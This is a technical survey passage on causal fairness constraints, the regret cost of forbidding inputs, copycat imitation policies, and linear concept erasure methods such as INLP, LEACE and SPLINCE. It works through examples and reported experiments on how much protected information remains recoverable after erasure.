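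Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from gender and high school. In this hypothetical population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and that quality affects the grade. Gender does not affect the grade, so the first step deletes the arrow from gender to the prediction, and gender has no response incentive even though the predictor observes it. Race can have a response incentive even though the predictor never observes it, because the path from race through high school to the prediction remains.

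Removing a sensitive input may be neither necessary nor sufficient. Removing gender doesn't make an optimal predictor less accurate, though it still protects against an imperfect predictor that has picked up a chance correlation. To end the incentive to respond to race, the university has to remove high school, the input that predicts grades. Information about race would then improve the predictions, so the incentive could return if the university later added another input correlated with race, such as a postcode. The designer has to repeat the check whenever the inputs change.

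The rule requires a correct causal graph and does not measure how strong an incentive is. Everitt and colleagues prove it for single decisions, although they note that choosing a whole policy can count as one decision. They add that designers sometimes want a response incentive, for example when a system should respond to its shutdown button.

Removing every input on a path from z may leave a policy with little useful information. In the opioid program, the policy would have to ignore pain. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, instead let the designer forbid some paths and permit others. Their constraint requires that the average prediction would stay the same if z changed from 0 to 1 along the forbidden paths and remained 0 along all others.

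This constraint is linear in the prediction function. If the direct path from z is among the forbidden ones, then for a score f = w·x + kz + b it becomes

k + w·e = 0,

where eⱼ is the average change in input xⱼ that z causes along the forbidden paths. With k = 0 this is the earlier equation w·u = 0, except that a causal effect e replaces the difference u between group averages.

Observed data cannot separate some combinations of causal paths. Suppose gender affects an applicant's degree subject, which affects the hiring decision both directly and through work experience. If the designer forbids the direct effect of subject but permits its effect through experience, the calculation requires the same applicant to have two subjects at once. Nabi and Benkeser show that observed data cannot determine the effect in such cases, even when the causal graph is known.

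### The price of a forbidden input

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, measure what a designer gives up by forbidding an input. In their setting the training records contain every relevant variable, but the deployed policy may not use some of them, for legal, ethical or practical reasons. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, the price is

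Δ = J(π*) − J(π*ₓ),

where π* is the best policy with access to everything and π*ₓ is the best policy that uses only the permitted variables x. This is regret that no permitted policy can avoid. A learned policy also has regret from estimation error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number n of recorded histories grows, but more data does not reduce Δ.

As an example, let z be a patient's disease subtype, which is 1 for half of patients and 2 for the other half. Treatment A yields a reward of 10 for subtype 1 and a reward of 2 for subtype 2. Treatment B yields a reward of 7 for both.

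| What the policy can use | Best rule | Average reward | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subtype z | A for subtype 1, B for subtype 2 | 8.5 | 0 |
| A proxy that matches z 90% of the time | A if the proxy indicates subtype 1, otherwise B | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| Neither | B for everyone | 7.0 | 1.5 |

With the proxy available, the performance loss caused by the constraint falls from 1.5 to 0.4, because the policy can recover most of z from the proxy. A small loss can therefore mean either that z is unimportant for the decision or that the policy can recover z from something else.

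A policy can also recover a protected input over time from the rewards of its earlier actions. Suppose each patient makes five visits, and the policy has no proxy but can remember earlier rewards. The best permitted policy tries treatment A at the first visit, infers the subtype from the reward, and then chooses as if it could see z. This earns 6 + 4 × 8.5 = 40 on average, compared with 35 for always choosing B and 42.5 for a policy that sees z. Withholding z therefore reduces the average reward over five visits by 2.5 instead of 7.5. Kim and colleagues allow such policies, because their permitted history includes past actions and rewards. A designer who wants to prevent this has to restrict the policy's memory as well.

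A designer who deletes z from the training data as well as from the deployed policy can incur more regret than the constraint alone causes. In the single-visit example without a proxy, suppose the clinicians in the records knew the subtype and gave A to 80% of patients with subtype 1 and 20% of those with subtype 2. Patients on A would then have averaged 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so without z in the records A looks better than B. But giving A to everyone would average only 6. The total regret would be 2.5, of which the designer could have avoided 1 by keeping z for training.

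Kim and colleagues do this by reweighting the records. Each record's weight is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, given only the permitted variables, divided by the probability that the earlier decision-maker chose it, given all of them. In the example, reweighting gives A its true average of 6. In their synthetic tests, when the withheld variables strongly affected earlier decisions, a method that discarded them learned worse policies, and its 95% confidence intervals missed the true reward far more often than they should have. The reweighted method achieved rewards close to those of a learner that had the variables at deployment.

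To test Δ, the researchers split the records in two. On one half, they learn a policy that uses every variable and another that uses only the permitted ones. On the other half, they estimate each policy's reward and compute a confidence interval for the difference. If the interval excludes zero, they reject the hypothesis that the restriction does not reduce the reward.

The test needs records of everything that influenced both past actions and outcomes, and every action must have had some chance of being chosen in every situation. Both learned policies must be very close to the best of their kind. When the withheld variables don't matter, the two policies may coincide, which makes the usual formula for the interval invalid. Kim and colleagues assume this case doesn't occur, so a result near zero is weak evidence that withholding the variables doesn't reduce performance.

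They applied the method to a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, withholding a cognitive test score, the disease subtype and four biomarkers. Restoring the subtype raised the average reward by 6.05 (95% interval 5.58 to 6.53), while the gain from each of the other five variables was near zero. A related procedure, which acquires a variable only if its benefit is statistically clear, selected the subtype in 58.7% of repetitions when acquisition was free. It selected nothing in 40.2%, so it often failed to detect the reward lost by withholding the subtype. Restoring only the subtype worked slightly better than restoring all six variables, probably because the extra variables added estimation error. Comparing a restricted policy with a fully informed one can therefore understate how much reward is lost by forbidding a useful variable.

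### Imitators that copied earlier actions

Temporal leakage takes a different form in robotics and autonomous driving. Behavioral cloning trains a policy to predict an expert's action from the expert's observations. Designers often supply several past observations, because a single camera frame does not show how fast other cars are moving. In several earlier studies, however, policies given this history drove worse than policies given a single frame. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) traced the problem to the expert's previous action, which a network can often recover by comparing two successive frames.

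Suppose an expert driver waits at a red light and then drives off. The expert's actions are a run of "brake" followed by a run of "throttle", so a policy that repeats the previous action predicts every action correctly except the one at the change. The earlier frames show the results of the expert's actions during training, but the results of the policy's own actions once it is driving. If the policy has just braked, the frames show a stationary car, so it brakes again and the car never sets off.

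Wen and colleagues looked for this behavior in six simulated robot tasks. For each task they trained one small network to predict the expert's next action from its previous nine, and another to do the same for the imitator. The imitator's actions were easier to predict in all six. On the Humanoid task, the mean squared error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator. The more predictable the imitator was relative to the expert, the less reward it tended to earn. One walking robot fell after keeping its right knee extended when it should have bent it.

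A policy that sees only the current frame can't copy the previous action in this way, but this hard constraint also removes the information about motion that the history was meant to supply. To remove less, Wen and colleagues trained a second network, called an adversary, to predict the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and trained the representation to make that prediction fail. Hiding everything about the previous action would have been harmful, because the correct next action is usually the same as the previous one. They therefore gave the adversary the correct next action as well, so that the representation had to hide only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. They also added noise to the representation and penalized the information it carried, and reported significantly better performance across their tasks.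 Both parts are penalties with finite coefficients, so they do not guarantee that the policy ignores the previous action.

Leaving past actions out of the inputs does not necessarily stop a policy from using them. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) credits Wen and colleagues with observing that imitators commonly recover past actions from the observation history, and that even policies that benefit from history often perform below their potential because they copy those actions. According to *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), a copycat policy has low error on both training and validation data but performs poorly once it controls the system. A copycat driving policy, for example, tends to brake late or not at all when a pedestrian appears.

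*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes two further remedies for driving systems and other imitators. Bansal and colleagues hid the vehicle's past positions in half of the training examples, forcing the network to use other cues. Seo and colleagues added a training penalty on leaked information about past actions. Neither remedy enforces an exact constraint, and the copycat problem remains a significant challenge for imitation learning, according to the 2025 paper.

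## Projecting a direction out of a network's representation

Wen and colleagues could not remove the expert's previous action by setting an input weight to zero, because no single pixel in a camera frame represents it. Free text poses the same problem. After Parasurama and Sedoc deleted names and gendered words from résumés, their classifiers could still identify gender. When information about z is spread through text, images or sensor readings, a designer can apply the constraint inside the network, where earlier layers may have concentrated that information in a few directions.

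The designer collects representations h from one layer, labels each with its value of z, and fits an eraser r. The network then passes r(h) to its later layers in place of h. A linear eraser has the form r(h) = Ah + b, where the matrix A sends at least one direction to zero. The designer needs z only to fit the eraser. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, trace the approach to the linear subspace hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts in linear subspaces of h. Linear erasure protects z only against linear predictors, and nonlinear probes can still recover it, as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out.

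### Erasers built from probes

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. It takes labelled representations and repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict z from the current representations.
2. Subtract from each representation its component along the probe's weight vector.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and stop if it does no better than guessing.

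The output is one matrix that combines all the projections. Each round removes one dimension if z has two values, and can remove several if z has more. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds to remove information about 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from the representation of the language model BERT. This removed 360 dimensions, but a probe could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

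In 2022 another group led by Ravfogel introduced R-LACE, which replaces the separate rounds with a minimax game:

max over A, min over θ: E[loss(θ·Ah, z)].

Here θ contains the weights of a linear predictor of z, and A is an orthogonal projection. The designer supplies the labelled representations and the number of dimensions to remove. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss and A to raise it, usually by gradient updates. The output is a single projection that removes that many dimensions. The erasure is exact only if training reaches the optimum of this game.

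### The equal-means theorem

INLP and R-LACE both train predictors to test whether z is still linearly predictable from h. Belrose and colleagues proved that h is linearly guarded exactly when the group means are equal, or equivalently when Cov(h, z) = 0, so one can check this without training a predictor.

The earlier argument that equal means are sufficient is an application of Jensen's inequality. For a linear predictor w·h + b and a convex loss L, it gives

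E[L(w·h + b, z)] ≥ E[L(w·E[h | z] + b, z)],

and the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess when the group means are equal.

For the converse, suppose z is 0 or 1, with z = 1 in a share p of cases. Take the logistic loss and start from the best constant guess, which has w = 0 and assigns probability p to z = 1. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to w at that point is

E[(p − z)h] = pE[h] − E[zh] = −Cov(h, z).

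If the covariance is not zero, a small step from w = 0 in the direction of Cov(h, z) lowers the loss, so some linear predictor has a lower loss than the constant predictor. Guardedness therefore requires zero covariance. As before, Cov(h, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the group means, so the means must be equal.

The theorem implies that a linear eraser Ah + b guards z if and only if A sends the vector c = Cov(h, z) to zero, because Cov(Ah + b, z) = A Cov(h, z). If z has two values, the eraser therefore needs to remove only one dimension. If z has k values, there is one covariance vector per value, and these vectors sum to zero, so removing k − 1 dimensions is always enough. The same condition applies to a numerical z such as age, but the guarantee then covers only squared loss.

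INLP needs many rounds because projecting out a probe's weight vector w sends c to zero only if w is parallel to c, which it usually is not. For example, the least-squares probe has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of h, because it accounts for the coordinates' correlations and differing variances.

Mean projection, which Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the right direction from the start. It computes the difference in class means, u = μ₁ − μ₀, from labelled representations and subtracts each representation's component along u. This orthogonal projection removes one dimension. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) is the same method when z has two values, and can handle more values by removing every direction in which h covaries with z. After either projection, every linear score satisfies the earlier constraint w·u = 0 when written as a function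 of the original h, regardless of who trains it or for what task.

### LEACE and the smallest change

Guardedness determines which direction A must send to zero, but not what A does to other directions. Of the choices that remain, LEACE uses the one that changes h least on average.

For a two-valued z, let ẑ = c·Σ⁻¹(h − μ), which is the best linear prediction of z from h, measured from the average of z. For any weights w,

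Cov(w·h, ẑ) = w·c = Cov(w·h, z),

so a linear score is uncorrelated with z exactly when it is uncorrelated with ẑ. LEACE regresses each coordinate of h on ẑ and subtracts the fitted part. What remains is uncorrelated with z. No other linear score that is uncorrelated with z comes closer to the original coordinate in mean square, because the subtracted part is a multiple of ẑ and so has no correlation with any permitted score. The regression slopes are c / (c·Σ⁻¹c), which gives

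r(h) = h − c ẑ / (c·Σ⁻¹c).

The general formula, which also covers more than two groups, is

r(h) = h − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2}(h − μ).

Here Σ^{+1/2} is the pseudoinverse of Σ^{1/2}, and equals Σ^{−1/2} when Σ is invertible. It whitens the centred representation, so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P then projects onto the span of the whitened covariance vectors Σ^{+1/2}Cov(h, z), Σ^{1/2} restores the original scale, and LEACE subtracts the result from h. LEACE again takes labelled representations as input, but computes only averages, covariances and one matrix decomposition. It outputs a matrix and an offset, which remove one dimension from the representation for two groups and at most k − 1 for k groups.

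Take a representation with two coordinates, Σ = diag(4, 1) and c = (1, 0.5). Whitening halves the first coordinate, so the whitened covariance is (0.5, 0.5) and every entry of P is 0.5. The matrix that LEACE applies to h − μ is

[[0.5, −1], [−0.25, 0.5]].

Multiplying the first row by c gives 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0, and the second gives −0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, so no covariance with z remains. If h₁ and h₂ are measured from their means, LEACE moves each point by −(h₁/2 + h₂)(1, 0.5). The factor h₁/2 + h₂ has variance 4/4 + 1 = 2, and (1, 0.5) has squared length 1.25, so the mean squared change is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Mean projection, which projects orthogonally along (1, 0.5), gives a mean squared change of (4 × 1² + 1 × 0.5²) / 1.25 = 3.4.

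An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest position on the line perpendicular to c. LEACE moves the points to a different line, which follows the spread of the data more closely. Some points move further under LEACE, such as (0, 1), which moves by a squared distance of 1.25 instead of 0.2. But (2, 0) moves by 1.25 instead of 3.2, and because the data vary more along the first axis, the average squared distance is smaller under LEACE.

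No affine eraser that guards z has a lower mean squared change than LEACE. The regression argument works for each coordinate separately, in any coordinate system, so this holds for Euclidean distance and every other distance defined by an inner product. LEACE may still remove information that a particular task needs.

The two projections correspond to the two ways of correcting a linear score described earlier. Applying an unchanged least-squares score to LEACE's output gives the same predictions as the constrained least-squares solution w*. Applying it to the output of mean projection is equivalent to the Euclidean projection of its weights.

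Guardedness is only approximate on new data. He and colleagues show that when z leaves a strong linear signal, the remaining squared distance between group means in whitened coordinates scales with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used for fitting.

### How the erasers perform

Belrose and colleagues compared the methods on BERT's last-layer representations of short biographies, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. Only LEACE reduced logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance while changing the representation only slightly. R-LACE came close but took about 100 times as long.

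LEACE lowered profession prediction accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap between men's and women's true positive rates, combined across professions, from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. The refitted classifier still gave men and women equal average scores, but the theorem doesn't constrain true positive rates.

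Erasing z from one layer of a deep network may not be enough, because later layers can compute a linear signal for z again from what remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They worked from the first layer to the last and fitted each eraser on representations that had already passed through the earlier ones, because each erasure changes the next layer's input.

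"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" uses concept scrubbing to test how far language models rely on parts of speech. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model had a prediction loss of 0.69 bits per byte, which did not change when random subspaces of the same size as the scrubbed ones were removed. Scrubbing with LEACE raised the loss to 1.73, and scrubbing with SAL raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a model that predicts each token from its frequency alone. Both methods remove all linear information about parts of speech, so much of SAL's effect must come from other damage, and using SAL alone would have overestimated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

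LEACE can lengthen some vectors, which an orthogonal projection never does. In early experiments, some models' representations grew until the computation failed. The researchers solved this by mixing LEACE's matrix with SAL's whenever LEACE would have increased the total variance. The mixture still guards z because both matrices send the same directions to zero.

### Probes that pick up task features

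A probe trained to predict gender may also give weight to other features that happen to improve its predictions. Projecting out the probe's weight vector then damages those features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even if the representation keeps gender in separate coordinates that predict it perfectly.

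They consider max-margin probes, which maximize the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose a résumé screener represents each applicant by a qualification feature q and a gender feature g, and that four kinds of applicant are equally common:

| z | q | g |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 3 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 |

The sign of g always equals z, and q is uncorrelated with z. A probe that uses only g makes no errors, and its nearest examples lie at a distance of 1 from the boundary. A probe that uses q + g also makes no errors, but all four examples lie √2 (about 1.41) from its boundary, so max-margin training produces this probe. Adding q widens the margin because q has the same sign as z in the two examples closest to the first probe's boundary.

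INLP then projects out (1, 1), which turns q into (q − g)/2. A screener that scored applicants by q alone, and so did not use gender, now gives a score of 2 to a qualified applicant with g = −3 and 0 to an equally qualified one with g = 1. The group means still differ, so INLP trains another probe and removes the one remaining dimension.

Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples with a single value of the unwanted concept, so that they would not learn to use it. They then tested INLP on these classifiers, whose behavior an ideal eraser would leave unchanged. They kept the classifiers fixed and varied how often the concept and the task label agreed in the data given to INLP.

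In a synthetic task, the classifier detected number words in a sentence, and the concept to be removed was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, at every degree of agreement between the concept and the label, and it fell faster when agreement was higher. When the researchers removed the concept of negation words from a classifier that detected contradictions between sentences, accuracy also fell to chance unless the concept and the label were uncorrelated. On two Twitter tasks, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the concept and the label were correlated.

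Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues checked the classifier in the synthetic task with 80% agreement, at the point where its accuracy began to drop. Changing the sentence length shifted its predicted probabilities by about 25%, a larger shift than before INLP. The projections had mixed the concept into features that the classifier used.

These results also undermine amnesic probing, which treats a drop in accuracy after erasing a concept as evidence that the model relied on it. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, accuracy dropped even though the classifiers didn't rely on the erased concept. Belrose and colleagues repeated an amnesic probing study of part-of-speech tags in BERT and found that the conclusion depended on the erasure method. INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, had its largest effect at layer 6, while LEACE, which removed 17, had little effect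 before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11.

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method based on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways. Mean projection and LEACE avoid the failure in the four-case example. The group means are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so mean projection removes g and leaves q unchanged. LEACE subtracts q + g from g, which gives (q, −q) and also keeps q intact. Like the probe, LEACE estimates z from the direction q + g, but it subtracts along the difference in means rather than along the probe's weights.

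The objection also applies in another form when the task feature itself correlates with z. Let x again be the proxy that matches z 90% of the time, and let h = (x, z). The covariance of h with z is (0.8, 1), and LEACE outputs (x − 0.8z, 0), so a classifier that used only x now depends on z. The first coordinate is the score from the earlier example, which averages zero in both groups but reveals z. Here the requirement of equal means causes the dependence, so choosing a better direction cannot prevent it.

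### Preserving covariance with the task

SPLINCE, which Holstege and colleagues introduced under the name SPLICE, lets the designer specify what the eraser must leave intact. It takes labels for the task, y, as well as for z, and imposes two constraints:

A Cov(h, z) = 0 and A Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y).

Among the matrices that satisfy both constraints, the method uses the one with the smallest mean squared change to the representation. It removes the same number of dimensions as LEACE. The constraints conflict if Cov(h, y) and Cov(h, z) are parallel, since no matrix can both remove and preserve the same direction.

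Suppose Cov(h, y) = (1, 0) in the two-dimensional example. LEACE would change this covariance to (0.5, −0.25). SPLINCE leaves it unchanged by using the matrix [[1, −2], [0, 0]], but this doubles the mean squared change in h from 2.5 to 5.

The set of directions that a matrix sends to zero is its kernel. Holstege and colleagues prove that two projections with the same kernel lead to identical predictions if the designer then retrains a linear model on their outputs, without regularization and with a loss that has a unique minimum. In the example, with h measured from its mean, the outputs are:

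- LEACE: (h₁ − 2h₂) × (0.5, −0.25)
- Mean projection: (h₁ − 2h₂) × (0.2, −0.4)
- SPLINCE: (h₁ − 2h₂) × (1, 0)

After SPLINCE, LEACE or mean projection, the representation carries the single number h₁ − 2h₂, which retraining can rescale as needed. The choice of eraser matters when the designer keeps the old weights or penalizes large ones. To reproduce h₁ − 2h₂, a linear model needs weights of length 1 after SPLINCE, 1.79 after LEACE and 2.24 after mean projection, so a penalty on large weights favors SPLINCE here.

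Holstege and colleagues tested this on biographies, predicting whether the subject was a professor after erasing gender. They varied how often profession and gender matched in the training data, while keeping the two uncorrelated in the test data. They retrained the last layer with a penalty on squared weights. As matches became more common, SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL, on average and on the combination of gender and profession where each method did worst. When 90% of the training examples matched, LEACE preserved only 7% of the squared length of the covariance between representation and profession, and SAL only 0.1%. SPLINCE's advantage disappeared as they weakened the penalty, which the theorem predicts. On the full dataset of 28 professions, where gender and profession are less closely linked, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable after retraining.

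The researchers also applied the erasers to the last layer of Llama language models, without retraining. They gave the models sentence openings such as "The plumber wanted that" and tested whether the models continued with "he" or "she". Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The researchers wanted to remove the stereotype and keep the facts. Each cell below shows two factors, first how much a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he", then how much the same increase in the factual score did. A factor of 1 means no effect.

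| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59, 15.71 | 0.80, 5.90 | 0.85, 12.14 | 0.79, 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84, 20.2 | 0.84, 4.81 | 0.88, 16.32 | 0.81, 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98, 19.02 | 0.87, 3.50 | 0.88, 7.68 | 0.82, 13.43 |

Every eraser removed most of the stereotype effect, and SPLINCE kept the strongest response to factual gender. However, the factor measuring that response rose by more than half in both Llama 2 models and fell by 29% in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance in the fitted data therefore does not guarantee that a fixed network will respond as before. In a separate test of identifying which profession a pronoun referred to, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of three models. Its performance fell as the researchers applied it to more layers of Llama 2 7B.

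### Equal means overall or within each task label

He and colleagues prove that SPLINCE cannot avoid the problem with the score x − 0.8z. Suppose the task label y and the protected attribute z are associated, and consider a linear score whose average depends on y but not on z once y is known. Its average then differs between the z groups, because y is more common in one of them. No linear score on a linearly guarded representation can differ in this way. Every such score therefore either fails to distinguish the task labels on average or depends on z among cases with the same label. SPLINCE preserves the task signal, so it leaves some covariance with z within at least one task label.

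Their medical example shows the size of the conflict. The task is to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays, and z is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat it. In a dataset of 19,237 images, 88% of those with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. He and colleagues derive a formula for how guardedness affects ranking, assuming normally distributed scores with equal variances. If a score separates sick from healthy patients with an AUROC of 0.90 within each tube group, the formula gives an AUROC of only about 0.62 for sick patients with a tube versus healthy patients without one. It gives 0.99 for sick patients without a tube versus healthy patients with one, a much rarer pairing.

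Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE, removes the representation's covariance with z within each task label. When y and z each have two values, it removes at most two dimensions. Fitting requires both labels, but the fitted transformation is the same for every case and needs neither label. In the earlier example, if the task label is x itself, then x is constant within each label, so the method removes the z coordinate and leaves x unchanged. The classifier that used only x therefore makes the same decisions, which still match z 90% of the time.

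He and colleagues report that on the chest X-rays the method recovered most of the linear task performance that LEACE had lost. Within each diagnosis, the amount of information about chest tubes that remained detectable was within a preset margin of the amount LEACE left. The method does not keep means equal across the whole population, so a linear probe can again predict z from the representation as a whole, at least to the extent that the task label predicts z.

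## What a separate reader can recover after projection

The hospital that receives processed X-ray embeddings can train any model to predict z, using the cases whose z it knows. It does not need to know how the eraser works, and it can use a neural network, which linear guardedness does not cover.

The smallest example of the problem uses two independent signs, a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The representation is h = (a, b) and the protected attribute is z = ab.

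| z | Possible values of (a, b) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| −1 | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The average of h is the same for both values of z, so Cov(h, z) = 0 and LEACE leaves h unchanged. But the product of its two coordinates, ab, always equals z. A neural network with two hidden units can compute this product, because ab = |a + b| − 1. Since b = az, the representation contains z only as a multiplier of another feature. This arrangement is called a product code, and networks can also learn it during training.

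A reader can recover part of z even from a linear score by applying a cut-off. The score a + b averages zero in both groups, but it is 2 or −2 when z = +1 and always 0 when z = −1. Guessing z = +1 when a + b is greater than 1, and −1 otherwise, is therefore right in three of the four cases.

### What a classifier's decisions reveal

Some readers see only the decisions that a classifier makes from the erased representation. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* examines whether these decisions can reveal z when the classifier is log-linear, such as logistic regression or its extension to several labels, softmax regression. Earlier work on linear erasure assumed that they cannot. The paper proves a version of this claim for classifiers with two labels and shows that it fails with more than two.

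The proof for two labels uses rounded predictors, which compute a linear score and give one value of z a probability of δ or 1 − δ, depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. A rounded predictor's gain is how much it lowers the expected log loss compared with the best rounded predictor that ignores its input. According to the theorem, if every rounded predictor gains less than ε from h, then every rounded predictor gains less than ε from the classifier's decision ŷ. Because ŷ is a single bit, a predictor that sees only ŷ can either ignore it or give a different answer on each side of the classifier's boundary, and a rounded predictor that sees h can do the same.

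LEACE does not guarantee that the theorem's premise holds. The score x − 0.8z from the earlier example is linearly guarded, but its sign matches z 90% of the time. A rounded predictor with δ = 0.9 can use that sign, so a two-label classifier trained on LEACE's output can still leak z.

The paper also gives a version based on accuracy. Suppose the two values of z are equally common and no linear classifier predicts z with an accuracy above ½ + ε. If a linear classifier accepts the two groups at rates that differ by g, then guessing z from its decision is correct with probability ½ + g/2, so g can be at most 2ε. In the product example, the best linear classifier has an accuracy of 75%, which allows a gap of 50 percentage points. Accepting when a + b > 1 produces exactly this gap, since it accepts half of the cases with z = +1 and none of the others.

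With four labels, a softmax classifier can reveal z completely. The paper's construction assigns one label to each quadrant of the plane, using the weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), where α is positive. The point (1, 1) gets scores of 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so the classifier chooses the first label. The other points likewise get the labels of their own quadrants. A second linear model can then recover z from the label by assigning +1 to the two quadrants where a and b have the same sign and −1 to the other two. This works even though each of the four scores has zero covariance with z, because choosing the largest score is a nonlinear step.

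The probability of the correct label is 0.78 at α = 1 and 0.995 at α = 3, and it approaches 1 as α grows. The paper gives 1 as the limit of the ratio of the correct label's probability to a wrong label's, but this ratio grows without bound. The general theorem covers any data that hyperplanes divide into regions, provided that all points in a region share the same z. The classifier then needs one label per region.

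The researchers tested both results on the dataset of biographies, using BERT representations from which they had removed gender with R-LACE. For the two-label case, they drew 15 random pairs of professions. On held-out biographies, ordinary profession classifiers revealed little about gender. Two-label classifiers trained to reveal gender leaked more, but still less than the original representations. When the researchers gave such classifiers between 2 and 64 labels, 4 to 8 were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. These labels did not correspond to professions, so the result shows what someone could deliberately hide in a classifier's output, not how much a normal classifier for many professions would leak.

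### Guardedness on new cases

The two-label classifiers trained to reveal gender succeeded partly because R-LACE's erasure did not carry over perfectly to new biographies. LEACE has the same problem, and He and colleagues derive its size as follows. Rescale the representation so that every coordinate has variance 1 within each group, and let δ be the true difference between the group means. The designer estimates it as δ + ξ, where ξ is sampling error, and removes the direction of that estimate. The estimate itself then vanishes, so whatever remains of δ is equal and opposite to what remains of ξ. Its squared length is approximately

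(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)),

where d and n are again the numbers of dimensions and fitting examples, and p is the share with z = 1. This holds when the original signal is strong compared with the error.

For normally distributed data, a linear score along the remaining difference would have an AUROC of Φ(√((d − 1) / (2n p(1 − p)))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the number of dimensions, n is the number of examples, and p is the proportion of examples in one group. With 768 dimensions and two equally common groups, the AUROC is about 0.65 for 10,000 examples and 0.55 for 100,000. A real attacker would do worse because they must estimate the remaining direction from other data.

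He and colleagues measured the effect on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for attributes such as smiling or wearing earrings. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as protected. Eighty-five of the pairs had enough images of every combination. They took embeddings from four vision models. They fitted LEACE on photographs of some people, trained attackers on photographs of others, and tested the attackers on a third group.

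A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time, as the theorem requires. On data from new people, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the vision model, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. Sampling error therefore explains only a small part of what the attackers recovered, and most of it was nonlinear information that LEACE had left in place.

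### Readers who know the task label

A recipient may also have the task label y, such as the diagnosis that accompanies each X-ray. If y and z are associated, the recipient can infer something about z from the label alone. He et al. call this imputation and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is what the representation reveals about z among cases with the same label.

Let β be the share of cases with y = 1 when z = 1, minus the same share when z = 0. Suppose the shares are 80% and 20%, so β = 0.6. Take one random case from each z group and rank the two by their labels. The case with z = 1 has the higher label with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The labels are equal with probability 0.32, and AUROC counts half of the ties, so the label alone has an AUROC of 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. In general it is

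½ + |β|/2.

This is also an upper limit for any attack on a representation that adds nothing about z once y is known. An attack that exceeds it proves conditional leakage, but one that stays below it does not rule leakage out.

When y and z are associated, LEACE cannot prevent conditional leakage without destroying the linear task signal, by the theorem that He and colleagues also applied to SPLINCE. Suppose y = 1 in 80% of cases with z = 1 and 20% of cases with z = 0, and a linear score is 1 point higher for y = 1 than for y = 0 within each z group. The labels then add 0.8 to the average score when z = 1 and 0.2 when z = 0. To keep the group averages equal, the score must be 0.6 lower (β times 1 point) for z = 1 than for z = 0 among cases with the same label. A reader who knows the label can look for that difference.

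A representation can reveal z to a reader who has the task label even when the label and z are independent. In the product example, let the label be a, which is independent of z. LEACE changes nothing, but z equals b when a = 1 and −b otherwise, so a reader with a separate linear rule for each label recovers z exactly. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) removes b and leaves a, which carries no information about z. A reader who has the label can sometimes recover z even if the representation is fully independent of z. If y and z are independent signs and the representation is their product yz, it is independent of z, but multiplying it by y recovers z.

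On CelebA, He and colleagues gave attackers the task label and measured their AUROC within each label, where 0.5 means the representation was no help. After LEACE, the average was between 0.860 and 0.900, and attackers kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of their original advantage over chance. Logistic regression could use only a little of this information. It reached 0.579 on embeddings from the vision model CLIP. It reached 0.619 on the third of attribute pairs with the strongest association, which is consistent with the theorem relating the linear leak to β.

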